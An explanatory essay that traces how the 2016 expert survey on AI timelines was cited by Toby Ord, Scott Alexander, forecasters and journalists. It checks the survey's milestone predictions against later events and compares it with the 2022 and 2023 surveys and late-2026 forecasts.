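The philosopher Toby Ord relied on the 2016 survey in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about threats to humanity's future. He was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had supported the survey. The LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the relevant pages.

Ord gave both the 50% date of 2061 and the 10% date of 2025. He warned that the result "should be interpreted with care" because it showed what experts found plausible rather than when AI would arrive, and the experts disagreed a lot. Few news stories in 2017 were as careful. He concluded that experts saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, as "plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century".

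Both parts of that conclusion are questionable. The 10% chance by 2025 came largely from a minority with very short forecasts. "More likely than not within a century" is true of the HLMI forecast, but the forecast for full automation of labor reached 50% only after 122 years, and Ord's main text does not mention that question. His argument depended only on the weaker claim that experts do not regard such AI as impossible, which the survey supports.

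Ord also used the survey to answer the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had called worry about AI "very much a fringe argument". Ord replied that 70% of respondents accepted Stuart Russell's argument about risk, that 48% wanted more priority for safety research, and that half gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. He read the 5% correctly, which many journalists did not. He described the real dispute as whether a threat that seems decades away should concern us now, but he didn't mention that 63% of respondents thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field.

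*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an excerpt from Ord's book that Nautilus published in April 2020, left out much of his caution. It kept the 50% chance by 2061 but not the 10% date or the advice to interpret the result with care. A picture caption added that AI researchers were "worried computers will soon accomplish every task", although the date in the article was 41 years away and the respondents had thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Ord stressed the uncertainty more in his essay *Broad Timelines* than in the book, arguing that people "shouldn't be sure" when AI will transform the world because there is too little evidence.

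AI Impacts (2016) keeps a list of works that cite its research, last updated in January 2024. It has 23 entries for the 2016 survey, and 18 of them are news stories and blog posts from 2017. The other five are later and include Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, about AI and power, and Ulrike Franke's 2021 study for the European Parliament, about AI governance as a tool of EU foreign policy. The list is incomplete, since it omits *The Precipice*. Policy writers also soon had a newer survey to cite, and the British government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI is listed under the 2022 survey.

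### What the disagreement proves

Scott Alexander, who disclosed his relationship with the lead author, drew two lessons from the survey in his June 2017 review on Slate Star Codex. The first was that AI experts have no firm view of when human-level AI will arrive. "Everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves," he wrote. He cited the gap between the survey's two main dates, which he gave as 2062 and 2139 because he counted from 2017, and the spread among individual respondents. Several were almost certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100.

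His second lesson was that the survey refuted two common claims. People had often told him that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, yet a few dozen respondents were certain it would arrive by then. Others said that real AI researchers did not believe in safety research, but nearly half of the respondents wanted society to give it more priority.

The two lessons are compatible. Contradictory answers make the average a poor guide to the date, but a few people holding an opinion are enough to disprove a claim that nobody holds it. The point about safety research does not depend on dates.

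Another calculation in the review is weaker. Alexander multiplied three shares of respondents: the 50% who gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance within ten years, the 40% who thought a rapid "intelligence explosion" more likely than not to follow, and the 70% who accepted Russell's argument. He concluded that about 14% of experts believed all three. He admitted assuming that the three beliefs were unrelated. The first share is also too high, because he took it from the aggregate forecast. Among respondents who named a year for a 10% chance, the median answer was 15 years away, so fewer than half can have put it within ten.

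Kelsey Piper's 2019 Vox article, also on AI Impacts' list, was headlined "Experts can't agree — and that could be a problem", which is close to Alexander's first lesson. Most 2017 headlines had presented the same survey's results as a date.

### "50% by 2061" as a data point

People who compare AI forecasts usually take one number from each source, and from this survey they have tended to take 2061. After a forecasting tournament in 2022, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published a table with the entry "2061: Grace et al, 2017: 50%". The table also lists two other expert surveys, with dates of 2060 and 2068. The three seem to agree closely, but the table omits the survey's date for full automation, 2138. It also expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", which suggests matching people, whereas the survey asked about machines that do every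 task better and more cheaply than people. A footnote partly addresses this by quoting the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who pointed out that HLMI is a more demanding standard than "transformative AI", the subject of her own forecast.

One team in the tournament cited the survey's successor as a sign that expected dates were getting closer. In August 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) had reported a new HLMI date of 2059 and said the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The team repeated this almost word for word. The expected wait had fallen by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys. The expected date was therefore only two years earlier, and the final analysis reduced that difference to one year.

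The year 2061 also appears in the economist Max Roser's article *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, but there it comes from the 2022 survey. Roser wrote that half of 356 experts gave a date before 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. He emphasized the experts' disagreement more than the date, showed each expert's answer as a separate line on a chart, and warned that rewording a question can change the answers a lot.

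### Checking the task dates

The predicted dates for single tasks are easier to test. Alexander checked all 32 milestones with the help of judges in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. At first the 2016 respondents looked astonishingly accurate. By his count, their dates had been too early as often as too late, and they had been badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they were 90% sure AI would have mastered by then. They had even predicted that AI would be able to write high-school essays in 2023, the year he judged that it reached that milestone.

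That success depends on which answers one uses. Alexander used the median year given for a 50% chance, but only half the respondents answered in that form. The aggregate forecast in the abstract, which uses everyone's answers, predicted that AI would write essays in 2026, three years later than it actually did.

Alexander lost his enthusiasm when he looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. By the time he wrote, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than the new respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Some had been reached before the survey began. For example, the AI Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

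He suspected that many people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a fairly hard problem, whatever the current year. Their predicted dates would then move six years later between surveys six years apart, while dates from people with a fixed year in mind would stay the same. The median shift was three years. On this view, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the numbers of years they usually give happened to be about right for that period.

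#### Where four of the dates stand in 2026

**Translation (2024).** The questionnaire's milestone required only translation about as good as that of a fluent person with no skill at translating. Alexander did not count this as reached in mid-2023, but current chatbots almost certainly manage it for the major languages. The milestone was much more modest than the headline in the trade publication Slator, "Predicting the End of the Human Translator".

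**High-school essays (2026).** AI reached this one early, as Alexander's check shows.

The forecast date for truck driving, 2027, has yet to arrive. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than those surveyed in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues. The forecast was only about when AI would be able to drive trucks, so the presence of human drivers in 2027 will not refute it.

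**Mathematical research (about 2060).** Progress has been much faster than the forecast, which the BBC reported in 2017 as 43 years. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in "DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture..." that a team of Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had later proved one case of that conjecture in number theory.

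Whether AI has fully reached the mathematics milestone is debatable. Grace and colleagues' wording requires a machine to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself. Mathematicians had posed both of these problems long before, and DeepMind's agents had Pagano's guidance. Credit for OpenAI's method is also disputed. According to Live Science (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies having seen. Still, solving the Navier–Stokes problem goes well beyond what a typical paper in a top journal requires. Even in 2023, respondents expected that solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes, was more than ten years away.

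#### When is a forecast wrong?

A milestone reached before its 50% date does not refute the forecast, because the forecaster gave even odds of that happening. The absence of HLMI by 2025 does not refute the aggregate forecast either, since it put the chance of HLMI by then at 10%.

The 2016 mathematics forecast is a single case, so even if AI has reached that milestone some thirty years early, this alone cannot show that the respondents were overconfident. It is fairer to judge many forecasts together. If the 2022 respondents had judged their uncertainty well, about three of the 32 milestones should have come before their 10% dates, but eight had already done so by mid-2023. This is strong evidence of overconfidence, though weaker than it looks, because one product accounted for five of the eight.

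### The later surveys and the 5% headlines

The figures below come mostly from the article by Grace and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
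| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 48% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The forecast date for full automation at first moved later, by 26 years as of 2022. Opinion on safety research changed as Alexander had hoped in 2017, when he wrote that the next survey might "break the 50% mark".

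Grace and colleagues released the 2023 results in January 2024, and this time many reporters led with the risk of human extinction. Of the nine articles AI Impacts lists, six mention extinction in their headlines, and five of those give the figure as 5%. New Scientist, which in 2017 had announced that AI would beat us at everything by 2060, wrote, "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". Business Insider called it "only a 5% chance".

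The experts had not become more alarmed. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, and the average had fallen from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The public debate had changed, after ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety. The headlines also left out that extinction was only the question's example of an extremely bad outcome. The 2023 survey did ask directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, in three wordings, and the median answers were 5% or 10%.

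Coverage of the dates had improved. VentureBeat put the 50% chance in its headline. Henshall's TIME article *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024) gave the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI and compared them with the previous survey's. He also reported that 10% of the experts gave such AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, while 18% did not expect it until after 2100. But he too left out full automation, although a similar question about it had produced a date 69 years later.

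### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some forecasters now expect very advanced AI within a year or two. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Musk's range of 2030 to 2040, which seemed early in 2017, is later than these forecasts.

This forecast and the survey's HLMI date describe slightly different milestones. The forecast is for AI that beats top experts at "virtually all tasks", while HLMI only has to beat ordinary workers, but at "every task" and at lower cost. The forecast also comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that specialises in such forecasts, whereas the surveys asked hundreds or thousands of researchers, many of whom had probably given the subject little thought. These differences can explain a gap of a few years, but hardly one of two decades.

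The two forecasts also differ on what comes first. In 2016 the survey's respondents put AI researcher last among four occupations, about 80 years away by Alexander's reading on Slate Star Codex. He joked that they had judged their own job the hardest to automate. In its November update, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company.
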